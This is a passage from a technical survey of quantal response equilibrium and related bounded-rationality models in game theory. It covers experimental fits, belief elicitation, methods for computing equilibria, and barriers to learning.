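Rogers and colleagues compared the models in 17 matrix games, which 74 students played once each. One measure of fit was how far a model's log-likelihood exceeded that of random choice. With separate parameters for every game, this margin was 226 points for cognitive hierarchy and 195 for QRE. With one parameter for all the games, it was 90 for cognitive hierarchy and 137 for QRE. Cognitive hierarchy was slightly better when fitted to each game separately, but the τ that worked in one game often failed in another.

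Two of the games show why neither model wins everywhere. The first is symmetric, and the numbers are a player's own payoffs, with the opponent's action across the top:

| | A | B | C | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | 59 | 51 | 0.17 |
| **B** | 91 | 27 | 51 | 0.20 |
| **C** | 51 | 43 | 53 | 0.63 |

B is the best response to uniform beliefs, A is the best response to B, and B is the best response to A. This chain of best responses never reaches C, although both players choosing C is a Nash equilibrium and most subjects chose C. The best-fitting cognitive hierarchy model has τ = 0, meaning that all players choose at random. QRE predicts that players choose C 64% of the time.

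The second game is a version of matching pennies in which one of each player's actions appears twice. Row players chose their unduplicated action 78% of the time. Cognitive hierarchy predicts 73%, while QRE predicts only 51% because logit gives each copy its own probability of being chosen. Best responders choose by expected payoff, regardless of how many copies an action has.

Truncated QRE fitted better than QRE in 15 of the 17 games and better than cognitive hierarchy in 10. It has two parameters and contains cognitive hierarchy as a limiting case, so some improvement was guaranteed. A betting game that the same subjects played 25 times gives a better idea of what it adds. There were four equally likely states, A to D. If both players bet, they received:

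| State | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 67 | 3 |
| **B** | 7 | 63 |
| **C** | 55 | 15 |
| **D** | 19 | 51 |

If either declined, each got 36 on average. Player 1 knew only whether the state was in the first pair or the second. Player 2 could recognise A and D but could not tell B from C.

A rational player 2 never bets in A. Player 1 should therefore decline when the state is A or B, since the bet can only go ahead in B, where player 1 loses. Knowing this, player 2 should decline when the state is B or C, and then player 1 should also decline when it is C or D. So two fully rational players never both accept a bet.

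Subjects bet often in the uncertain cases, but player 2 rarely got the easy decisions wrong, betting 5.5% of the time in A and 96.7% in D. QRE predicts 12.9% and 78.7%, because a λ low enough to explain the uncertain bets predicts too many mistakes in player 2's easy decisions. Cognitive hierarchy gets the easy decisions right but underpredicts betting by player 1 when the state is A or B. Truncated QRE predicts 4.8% and 95.2% for the easy decisions, matches player 1 almost as well as QRE does, and has a log-likelihood 27 points higher than QRE's. At least in this game, both false beliefs and noisy responses are needed to explain how subjects bet.

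### Noise that grows with each step of reasoning

Noisy introspection, a model that Goeree and Holt published in 2004, relaxes both assumptions without sorting players into levels. It assumes that players find it harder to think about what someone else thinks than about their own choice, and harder still to think about what that person thinks about them. The model therefore gives each further step of reasoning a lower precision, until the player is in effect guessing.

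Suppose that in matching pennies Row has λ = 1 and that precision halves with every step of reasoning. Row expects Column to play Right with probability 0.557 and plays Top with probability 0.969. Column, reasoning in the same way, expects Row to play Top with probability 0.873 and plays Right with probability 0.678. Each player therefore underestimates the probability of the other's action. If precision stayed at 1 through every step, the calculation would give the QRE, with probabilities of 0.894 for Top and 0.687 for Right, and both players' beliefs would be correct.

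Evans and Prokopenko build a similar idea on the processing cost described earlier. In their Quantal Hierarchy model, the resources available at step k are

β_k = βγ^k,

where β governs how often players make errors and γ, between 0 and 1, governs how fast resources shrink as reasoning goes deeper. Once β_k is practically zero, the player falls back on the prior, which is uniform, and the chain ends there. The player then works back up from that point, responding more precisely at each step.

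Their simplified bargaining game shows what γ does. A player asks for a percentage of a pie, and a "fairness calculator" accepts or rejects the request. The calculator gets what is left if it accepts and 50 if it rejects. With infinite β and γ = 1, the player foresees that the calculator will reject anything above 50 and asks for 49, the largest whole number that is sure to succeed. With γ = 0, the player believes that the calculator accepts half of all requests whatever their size, and asks for 100. Between these extremes, the request can fall below 49. A best-responding player who expects the calculator to have a precision of 0.1 asks for 39, which leaves a margin for the calculator's mistakes.

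With γ = 1 and a uniform prior, the model becomes the logit form of agent QRE, and if β also goes to infinity, it gives perfect backward induction. These results are exact when a game has a last move. In a simultaneous game with γ = 1, the chain never ends, so a finite calculation can only approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies with infinite β, even the approximation fails because exact best responses cycle, as described above. The model can also only approximate level-k, because an exact level-k player would need infinite resources for k steps and none after that, while βγ^k shrinks by the same proportion at every step.

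Evans and Prokopenko tested the model on data from earlier experiments by repeatedly fitting it to half of the data and predicting the other half. They ranked five models by their prediction errors, with 1 the best:

| Type of game | Quantal Hierarchy | QRE | Cognitive hierarchy | Level-k | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market entry | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Beauty contest | 1.83 | 1.17 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
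| Centipede | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Bargaining | 1.27 | 1.73 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Overall | 1.37 | 1.75 | 3.2 | 4.12 | 4.55 |

The second parameter helped most in the centipede games, where players have several moves to think through. In the six-move version, the Quantal Hierarchy model's error was 0.35 and QRE's was 1.12.

QRE did better in five of the six beauty contests. In this game, people guess a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The result is surprising because the beauty contest is the standard example of level-k reasoning, in which level 1 guesses 33, level 2 guesses 22, and so on. But real guesses are spread widely around these values, and some are above 67, which cannot be a best response to any belief about the other guesses.

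The poor ranking of level-k is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because Evans and Prokopenko fitted a single level to everyone in a game, whereas most researchers who use level-k estimate a mixture of levels. For the market entry and bargaining games, the best single level was usually 0, which is random choice. They also tested predictions on new observations of the same game to which they had fitted the parameters. The fitted β ranged from 0.05 in one beauty contest to 19 in the six-move centipede game, so we could not use a value from one kind of game to predict play in another.

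### Models without a belief hierarchy

A different way to relax mutual consistency is to let beliefs vary around the truth. In Evan Friedman's noisy belief equilibrium, players best respond to their beliefs, but each belief is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the opponent's actual play. Beliefs about the probability of an action are too high as often as they are too low, and they tend to rise when the actual probability rises.

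In matching pennies, Row plays Top whenever the belief drawn about Right is below 0.9. If Column actually plays Right less than 90% of the time, more than half of the draws are below 0.9, so Row favours Top. Most of Column's draws then put the probability of Top above one half, so Column favours Right. Regular QRE imposes the same conditions and allows the same rectangle of outcomes. According to Friedman and Ward, the two models allow exactly the same choices in every two-by-two game whose only Nash equilibrium is fully mixed. We therefore can't tell from the observed frequencies in one such game whether the noise is in the choices or in the beliefs.

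Other games can distinguish noisy belief equilibrium from QRE. In noisy belief equilibrium, players best respond to their beliefs and so never choose a strictly dominated action, which rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. QRE allows some cooperation, and subjects do cooperate. On the other hand, doubling all payoffs leaves the prediction of noisy belief equilibrium unchanged, while logit QRE with a fixed λ predicts far fewer mistakes.

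Goeree and Louis's M equilibrium requires players to choose more often the actions that are better given their beliefs, without specifying a distribution. Those beliefs can be wrong and can differ between people, as long as they rank the actions in the same order as actual play does. In matching pennies, for example, Row may believe that Right has any probability below 0.9, and Column may believe that Top has any probability above 0.5. Although M equilibrium does not require correct beliefs, it allows essentially the same choices as all regular QRE taken together.

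Goeree and García-Pola argue that the sets M equilibrium predicts are sometimes too large and sometimes too small. If one action pays $10 and the other nothing, M equilibrium allows players to choose the worthless action almost half the time. In one of their games with three actions, it allows only uniform play and uniform beliefs, which the data reject. Their S equilibrium requires only that beliefs correctly identify the best action, and it adds a parameter that controls the size of the predicted set. 78% of the beliefs they observed met this looser requirement.

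### What people say they expect

All of these models involve claims about players' beliefs, so researchers have started asking subjects what they believe. They usually pay subjects for accuracy, using a rule that makes honest reporting the subject's best choice.

Goeree and Louis used five matching pennies games that differ only by constants that do not affect incentives. Nash equilibrium, logit QRE and level-k each predict the same behaviour in all five. Subjects' choices and beliefs differed from game to game, and in every game their beliefs differed from the actual choices. About 65% of choices were best responses to the beliefs the subject had just reported. A response rule that does not depend on payoff differences, such as the Luce rule, could allow choices to vary between games, but no version of QRE that requires correct beliefs can explain subjects' incorrect beliefs.

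The size of the error varies a good deal. In three of Goeree and García-Pola's games, the most popular action had these frequencies:

| Game | Actual frequency | Average belief |
|---|---|---|
| First game of the previous section | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Second game of the previous section | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Game where regular QRE predicts uniform play | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Subjects identified the most popular action each time but underestimated its popularity by up to 36 percentage points. Beliefs in such experiments are often too close to uniform.

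Logit QRE fitted the first of these games almost perfectly, with λ of about 0.06. If we replace the correct beliefs with the average reported ones, the expected payoffs become 68 for R, 136 for B and 100 for Y, and a logit rule with λ of about 0.034 fits the choices just as well. The close fit was therefore no evidence that beliefs were correct, because a different estimate of λ can compensate for wrong beliefs.

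Friedman and Ward looked directly for noise in beliefs. They gave 110 students six asymmetric matching pennies games and asked for their beliefs about each game five times, in random order and without feedback. A subject's highest and lowest answers for the same game differed by more than 20 percentage points on average. Subjects learned nothing new between answers, so much of this variation must be noise of some kind.

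The errors also depended on the role. Player 1, whose prize changed from game to game, had nearly correct beliefs on average, leaning only slightly towards uniform. Player 2 expected player 1 to go for the large prize almost every time, but player 1 chose close to evenly. Friedman and Ward think that facing the unequal payoffs made player 1 reason more deeply. In support, they found that subjects in player 1's role also expected more sophistication from others in unrelated games, even though the roles were assigned at random. When they calculated the effect of removing each kind of noise, noise in choices mattered more for player 1 and noise in beliefs mattered more for player 2.

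Reported beliefs are an imperfect measure of the beliefs people act on. In the game with a prize of 80, player 1 chose the action with the large prize 50% of the time before being asked about beliefs and 38% afterwards. Friedman and Ward attribute the change to the questions. Asking people what they expect apparently makes them think about it, so measuring beliefs may also change them.

### First encounters and experienced players

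Defenders of QRE can reply that mutual consistency was never meant to describe the first time people play a game. If players reach correct beliefs by learning, we should expect them to be wrong at the start. Holt and Goeree (1999), in *Stochastic game theory*, treat initial decisions, learning and steady-state behaviour as separate things to explain. Rogers and colleagues likewise suggest models with inconsistent beliefs for games that people play once. In the pricing experiment, level-k comes close to the first-round prices and QRE to the later ones, which fits this distinction well.

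The reply answers Friedman and Ward's evidence, since they deliberately withheld feedback and their subjects had no chance to correct their beliefs. It is less convincing against Goeree and Louis, whose subjects played each matching pennies game for eight rounds and saw their opponent's choice every time. Eight rounds may be too few, but without an estimate of how much experience is enough, a defender can make that objection to any number of rounds.

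The reply also rules out settings where QRE has sometimes done well. Students played the 17 matrix games of Rogers and colleagues only once each, so a model of experienced players should do badly there. Yet QRE, with a single parameter for all the games, fitted better than cognitive hierarchy. Learning cannot explain that success. A likelier reason is that noisy responses to payoffs help describe almost any behaviour, even when the beliefs behind them are wrong.

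## Why most applications are to simple games

Researchers have tested QRE mostly on games like those above, with two players and a handful of actions each. One reason is that a QRE is a fixed point, which complicates its calculation in all but the simplest games, as Goeree and colleagues remarked in 2005. Better software has since made this easier. But even when researchers can compute a QRE, real players may not reach the equilibrium of a complicated game, and one λ may not describe their mistakes when they have hundreds of actions.

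### What makes a QRE expensive to compute

Because every player's probabilities depend on everyone else's, even the two logit equations for matching pennies have no closed-form solution. In larger games, even calculating expected payoffs is slow. With 10 actions each, two players have 100 possible combinations of actions, five have 100,000 and ten have 10 billion. A program cannot skip any combination, because a QRE gives every action a positive probability. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) reports that these calculations take up the overwhelming majority of the computing time.

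Games with successive moves grow even faster if we write them as a table. Each row or column of the table is a complete plan, which states what a player would do at every point where that player might have to move. Consider a game of Selten's with three players:

- Player 1 chooses Left or Right.
- After Left, player 2 either ends the game or passes the move back to player 1, who then chooses to stop or continue.
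- Player 3 has two actions and moves either after Right or after player 1 continues, without knowing which of these happened.

Player 1 makes two choices with two options each, which gives four plans. Two of these begin with Right and differ only in a choice that never arises, so three distinct plans remain. Players 2 and 3 have two plans each. The table therefore has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells, although the game can end in only six ways.

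The number of plans grows much faster than the number of decisions. A card player who must decide whether to bet or fold with each of 10 possible cards has 2^10 = 1,024 plans. With 52 possible cards, the number is about 4.5 quadrillion.

There is also a theoretical obstacle to computing QRE, because tracing the principal branch to its end finds a Nash equilibrium. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and no known algorithm for PPAD-complete problems runs in time polynomial in the size of the game. Better programming cannot avoid this difficulty in general. However, the result concerns the hardest games and the limit as λ goes to infinity. Experimenters choose games with a simple structure, and their subjects' estimated λ is usually finite.

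### Why repeated responses can fail

The obvious way to find a QRE is to guess the players' choice probabilities, calculate each player's noisy response to them, and repeat with the new probabilities until they stop changing. In matching pennies with a prize of 10, this works at λ = 1 but not at λ = 2.

To see why, suppose the players start close to the QRE, where Top has probability t and Right has probability r. A logit probability p changes by λp(1 − p) for each unit change in the payoff gap. Row's gap is 9 − 10r and Column's is 2t − 1, so the slopes of their responses are

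- Row's response to r: −10λt(1 − t)
- Column's response to t: 2λr(1 − r)

If Column responds to a small error in t and Row then responds to Column, the original error has been multiplied by the product of the two slopes. The product is negative, so the error changes sign each time, and its size is

S = 20λ²t(1 − t)r(1 − r).

Errors shrink if S is below 1 and grow if it is above 1:

| λ | Top in the QRE | Right in the QRE | S |
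|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.687 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.888 | 0.762 | 0.81 |
| 1.7 | 0.879 | 0.784 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.861 | 0.809 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.896 | 44.6 |

S reaches 1 when λ is about 1.66. At λ = 2, the probability of Top eventually alternates between 0.60 and 0.998. The QRE still exists, at 0.861, but the procedure never converges to it.

Taking smaller steps can help the process converge. Suppose both players adjust at once, each moving a fraction w of the way from their current log odds to those of the noisy response. Near the QRE, the errors shrink if (1 − w)² + w²S is below 1, that is, if w is below 2/(1 + S). Any w up to about 0.8 works at λ = 2, but at λ = 10 the players can move only 4% of the way each time. Even small steps will not lead to equilibria that repel nearby play, such as the middle one in the coordination game.

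### Following the path from uniform play

Gambit, the free software package that Zhang and Turocy used, avoids this problem by starting from a QRE it already knows and moving to others nearby. Its method has five steps:

1. Start at λ = 0, where every player chooses uniformly.
2. Use the derivatives of the equilibrium conditions to find the direction of the path, and take a short step in that direction.
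3. Correct the result with Newton's method, which uses the same kind of derivatives to bring the probabilities back to a point where the conditions hold.
4. Lengthen the next step if the correction was quick, and shorten it if the correction was slow.
5. Stop when no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching, by default one hundred-millionth of the game's payoff range.

In matching pennies at λ = 0, Top is worth 4 more than Bottom, and Column's two actions are worth the same. The probability of Top therefore rises at a rate of 0.25 × 4 = 1 per unit of λ, and that of Right does not change. At λ = 0.1, these rates predict probabilities of 0.6 for Top and 0.5 for Right. One Newton correction with λ held at 0.1 changes these to 0.5975 and 0.5049, which are correct to four decimal places.

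Gambit measures its steps along the path rather than in units of λ, so it can follow the path around a bend where λ falls. A single step can also change λ by a very large amount once play has almost stopped changing. In a sample run in the documentation, the first step raises λ by 0.02 and the last raises it by almost 98,000, to over a million. Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria* shows the path ending within 0.00002 of the Nash equilibrium in Ochs's matching pennies game.

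The algorithm works with the logarithms of the probabilities. According to Bland's *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*, a program that works with the probabilities themselves tends to jump to values below zero or above one. Bland and Turocy note that home-made path-following programs often get stuck where branches cross, although a program can detect a crossing and continue. To trace any other branch, the researcher needs a starting point on it, such as a Nash equilibrium with a very large λ, and finding one may be just as hard.

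Researchers with large games have often avoided computing the fixed point by treating the observed choice frequencies as the players' beliefs. Bland and Turocy show that this shortcut can distort a comparison between treatments. They simulated two versions of an auction from a QRE with λ = 16. The shortcut gave median estimates of 12.9 in one version and 15.0 in the other, while the full method gave 16.1 and 16.2. Someone using the shortcut might conclude that bidders were more precise in the second version, even though λ was the same in both.

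They also doubt that the shortcut is necessary. With two players, the effect of an opponent's probability on an action's expected payoff is an entry in the payoff table, so the program gets most of its derivatives without extra computation. They computed the QRE path of a two-bidder auction with 50 possible values for each bidder and 100 possible bids in about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer. A complete plan for this auction assigns a bid to each value, so each bidder has 100^50 = 10^100 plans. The calculation is feasible because it uses agent QRE, which treats the bid at each value as a separate noisy choice and therefore needs only 50 × 100 = 5,000 probabilities per bidder.

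### Sequential games without a table of plans

Agent QRE and QRE over complete plans are different models with different predictions. In Selten's game at λ = 0, player 1 chooses Left half the time under agent QRE, but two thirds of the time under QRE over the three distinct plans, because two of those plans begin with Left. A researcher who wants to use QRE over complete plans seems to need the full table.

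*Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026) shows how to avoid having a variable for each plan by using the sequence form, an older representation of sequential games. The sequence form has a variable for each sequence of a player's own actions, such as "Left, then continue". The variable is the product of the probabilities of those actions. If player 1 chooses Left with probability 0.6 and would then continue half the time, the variable for "Left, then continue" is 0.3. The values for "Left, then stop" and "Left, then continue" must add up to the value for "Left". Player 1 has five sequences in Selten's game, including the empty one. The card player with 52 cards has 105 sequences, compared with 4.5 quadrillion plans.

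Each player in Hou's formulation maximises

(1 − t) × expected payoff + t × entropy,

where the entropy of the choice at each decision point counts in proportion to the probability that the player's own earlier actions allow the game to get there. Here t is a weight between 0 and 1. Hou proves that the equilibria of this modified game are exactly the logit QRE over complete plans, with λ = (1 − t)/t. At t = 1 only entropy matters and the solution is known, so a program can start there and follow the path as t falls towards zero.

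Hou solved three small games this way, including Selten's, which has three players, four decision points and eight actions in total. The runs started from randomly chosen probabilities instead of uniform play, which amounts to giving players a different prior. They ended at Nash equilibria. Hou leaves larger games to future work. The number of variables grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree, but we can't infer from three small examples how many steps a large game would need.

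### Large games with a helpful structure

Symmetry can reduce even a game with many players to one equation. In the volunteer's dilemma described earlier, 100 people can produce 2^100 combinations of choices, more than 10^30. If we assume that everyone volunteers with the same probability p, we need to solve only

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(0.8(1 − p)^99 − 0.2))).

The right-hand side falls as p rises, so there is one solution, and we can find it to six decimal places by halving an interval 20 times. But assuming symmetry rules out equilibria in which some people volunteer more than others.

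A continuous range of choices can be easier to handle than a long list. In an all-pay auction, two bidders both pay what they bid, and the higher bidder gets a prize worth 1. Let f(b) be the density of the opponent's bids. A slightly higher bid raises the chance of winning at rate f(b) and costs 1 per unit, so the expected payoff changes at rate f(b) − 1. Under logit, the logarithm of a bidder's own density changes at λ times that rate. In a symmetric equilibrium both bidders have the same density, so

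f′(b) = λf(b)(f(b) − 1).

If bids can range from 0 to 2, the solution is

f(b) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(b − 1))).

This is an explicit formula for a game with infinitely many actions. As λ grows, the density approaches the Nash equilibrium, in which bids are uniform between 0 and 1. At λ = 5, the density falls smoothly from 0.99 at a bid of 0 to 0.5 at a bid of 1, and the two bidders together pay about 12.5% more than the prize is worth. Simon Anderson, Goeree and Holt studied all-pay auctions with continuous bids in 1998. Bland and Turocy point out that the 1998 analysis was possible because the payoff difference between neighbouring bids is easy to calculate. The same feature speeds up numerical methods when bids are discrete.

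In two-player zero-sum games, small steps towards the noisy response can replace path-following. Samuel Sokota and colleagues studied an algorithm of this kind in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022). Each update weighs expected payoff against the distance from the current strategy and from a fixed reference strategy. If the reference is uniform and a player has two actions, the player's log odds move part of the way towards those of the noisy response, as in the small-step method above. Sokota and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, each update shrinks the error by at least a constant factor, including in games with successive moves. Ma's 2026 paper on networked zero-sum games extends results of this type to more players.

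Zero-sum games suit this approach because one player's gain is the other's loss. When one player makes an error, the responses to it move play around the equilibrium instead of reinforcing the error, and the penalty for departing from the reference strategy draws play toward the equilibrium. In a coordination game, by contrast, a departure by one player encourages the other to follow. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2023) notes that most work with such penalties is on two-player zero-sum games. It also describes a version that uses a known human strategy as the reference, which keeps the computed strategy close to how people play.

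### Can players find what analysts struggle to compute?

Goeree and Louis's objection that error-prone players could not solve for a QRE is stronger if a computer needs 20 minutes to find one. Computer scientists have made a similar objection to Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues quote Kamal Jain: "If your laptop can't find it then neither can the market."

Daskalakis and colleagues propose smooth Nash equilibrium, which is easier to compute. It requires players to do only as well as they could with strategies that spread their choices over many actions. With 100 actions, for example, the comparison might include only strategies that give no action a probability above 10%. If the number of players, the required spread and the accuracy are fixed, a randomised algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium in a time that does not depend on the number of actions. They add that QRE has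 no equally natural notion of an approximate equilibrium. The computational advantage of smooth Nash equilibrium is not evidence that people play this way.

Defenders of QRE can answer that players learn the probabilities from experience, however hard the equations are to solve. McKelvey and Palfrey also expected λ to rise with experience, but Olivier Compte challenges this in the 2025 version of *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*. He argues that experience improves a player's payoff estimates only while the others' behaviour stays roughly the same, and that high precision can itself make behaviour unstable.

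His model starts at λ = 0 and raises λ in small steps until repeated noisy responses no longer return to the QRE. The λ at which this happens is the barrier to learning. In matching pennies, it is the λ ≈ 1.66 found earlier, where S reaches 1 and the probabilities of Top and Right are 0.88 and 0.78. Doubling all payoffs would halve the barrier but leave these probabilities unchanged. The model can therefore explain why mistakes do not become rarer when stakes rise, which logit with a fixed λ cannot.

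In matching pennies, players would have to keep mixing even without noise. Another of Compte's examples has a pure equilibrium that players fail to learn. The numbers are a player's own payoffs, with the opponent's action across the top:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| **2** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The first three actions work like rock, paper, scissors, and the only pure Nash equilibrium has both players choose action 4. But action 1 does almost as well as action 4, so noisy players choose it often, which makes action 2 attractive, and then action 3. Learning becomes unstable at a precision of 2.42, where players choose action 4 only 30% of the time. It becomes stable again above 29, but players whose precision rises gradually never reach that level. If the payoff of 0.9 is lowered to 0.49, the unstable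 range disappears and players learn to choose action 4 every time.

The barrier can be just as wide in games with many actions. In a version of the centipede game, two players choose exit times from 1 to 100. The earlier time determines the size of the pie, and whoever exits first gets 70% of it. Precision stops at 0.3, where the most common exit time is 42. At a precision of 10, the best exit time falls step by step from 60 to 3 and then jumps back to 60. It settles at 2 only when precision reaches about 30.

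The evidence for these barriers is mixed. For Ochs's matching pennies game, the same calculation as above puts the barrier at a λ of about 2.5, in the units McKelvey and Palfrey used. They estimated λ at 3.3 for rounds 33 to 48, so the subjects seem to have passed the barrier, though estimates of λ from small samples are imprecise. In two centipede experiments that Compte examines, players exited earlier than his model predicts.

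The barrier also depends on how fast players adjust. Compte's players respond fully to the latest behaviour, and he acknowledges that adjusting more gradually would be more stable. Hofbauer and Hopkins showed that in matching pennies, players who respond to the average of all past choices converge at any precision. Slower adjustment could therefore get players past the barrier, but it would take many more rounds than most experiments run.

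A better algorithm would not resolve the doubt about whether players reach the equilibrium, because that doubt comes from QRE's assumption of mutual consistency. The failure of simple iteration and the size of the table, by contrast, are limitations of the tools used to compute the equilibrium.

### Many actions and a single λ

Large games also create a problem for the logit formula itself. Suppose λ is 5 and one action is worth 1 more than each of the others. The player chooses the best action 99% of the time if there is one alternative, 60% of the time if there are 99, and 13% of the time if there are 1,000. To choose it 90% of the time, the player needs a λ of 2.2 with one alternative and 9.1 with 1,000. A λ estimated from a small game may therefore predict far too many mistakes in a large one, even if people are equally careful in both.

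The number of actions matters less if payoffs change smoothly. Letting firms set prices in cents instead of dollars adds good and bad prices in the same proportion, so the predicted distribution of prices barely changes. Compte similarly finds that his predictions for centipede games hardly depend on whether players have 40 or 100 possible exit times.

But people do not treat neighbouring numbers alike. Bland and Turocy remark that if subjects can choose any whole number from 0 to 1,000, most will choose multiples of 10 or 100, and the vast majority of numbers will never appear in the data. Logit gives 500 and 501 almost the same probability if their payoffs are almost the same. If all the numbers had the same payoff, it would predict multiples of 10 only 10% of the time. A non-uniform prior could correct this, if the researcher had independent evidence for it.

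Researchers often remove actions that would be implausible mistakes. In their 2002 study of auctions, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey did not allow bids above the bidder's own value. This is sensible, since few people would make such bids, but it means the modeller has ruled out some costly mistakes before λ has any effect.

The choice of which strategies to include matters even more when a strategy is a complete bidding rule. If values and bids are continuous, there are too many possible rules to define a uniform distribution over them. One solution is agent QRE, which treats each value separately. Compte instead assumes that players consider only a few simple rules, such as bidding a fixed percentage of their value. In one of his all-pay auctions, players choose among 20 such percentages and the equilibrium bidding rule of the unrestricted auction. That rule is also the only pure equilibrium of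 the restricted game, but players end up using it just 10% of the time. If the percentages are more than 26 points apart, which leaves at most four of them, players learn to use the equilibrium rule every time. Whether these bidders learn to play the equilibrium therefore depends on the modeller's list of strategies, which is not part of the auction's rules.
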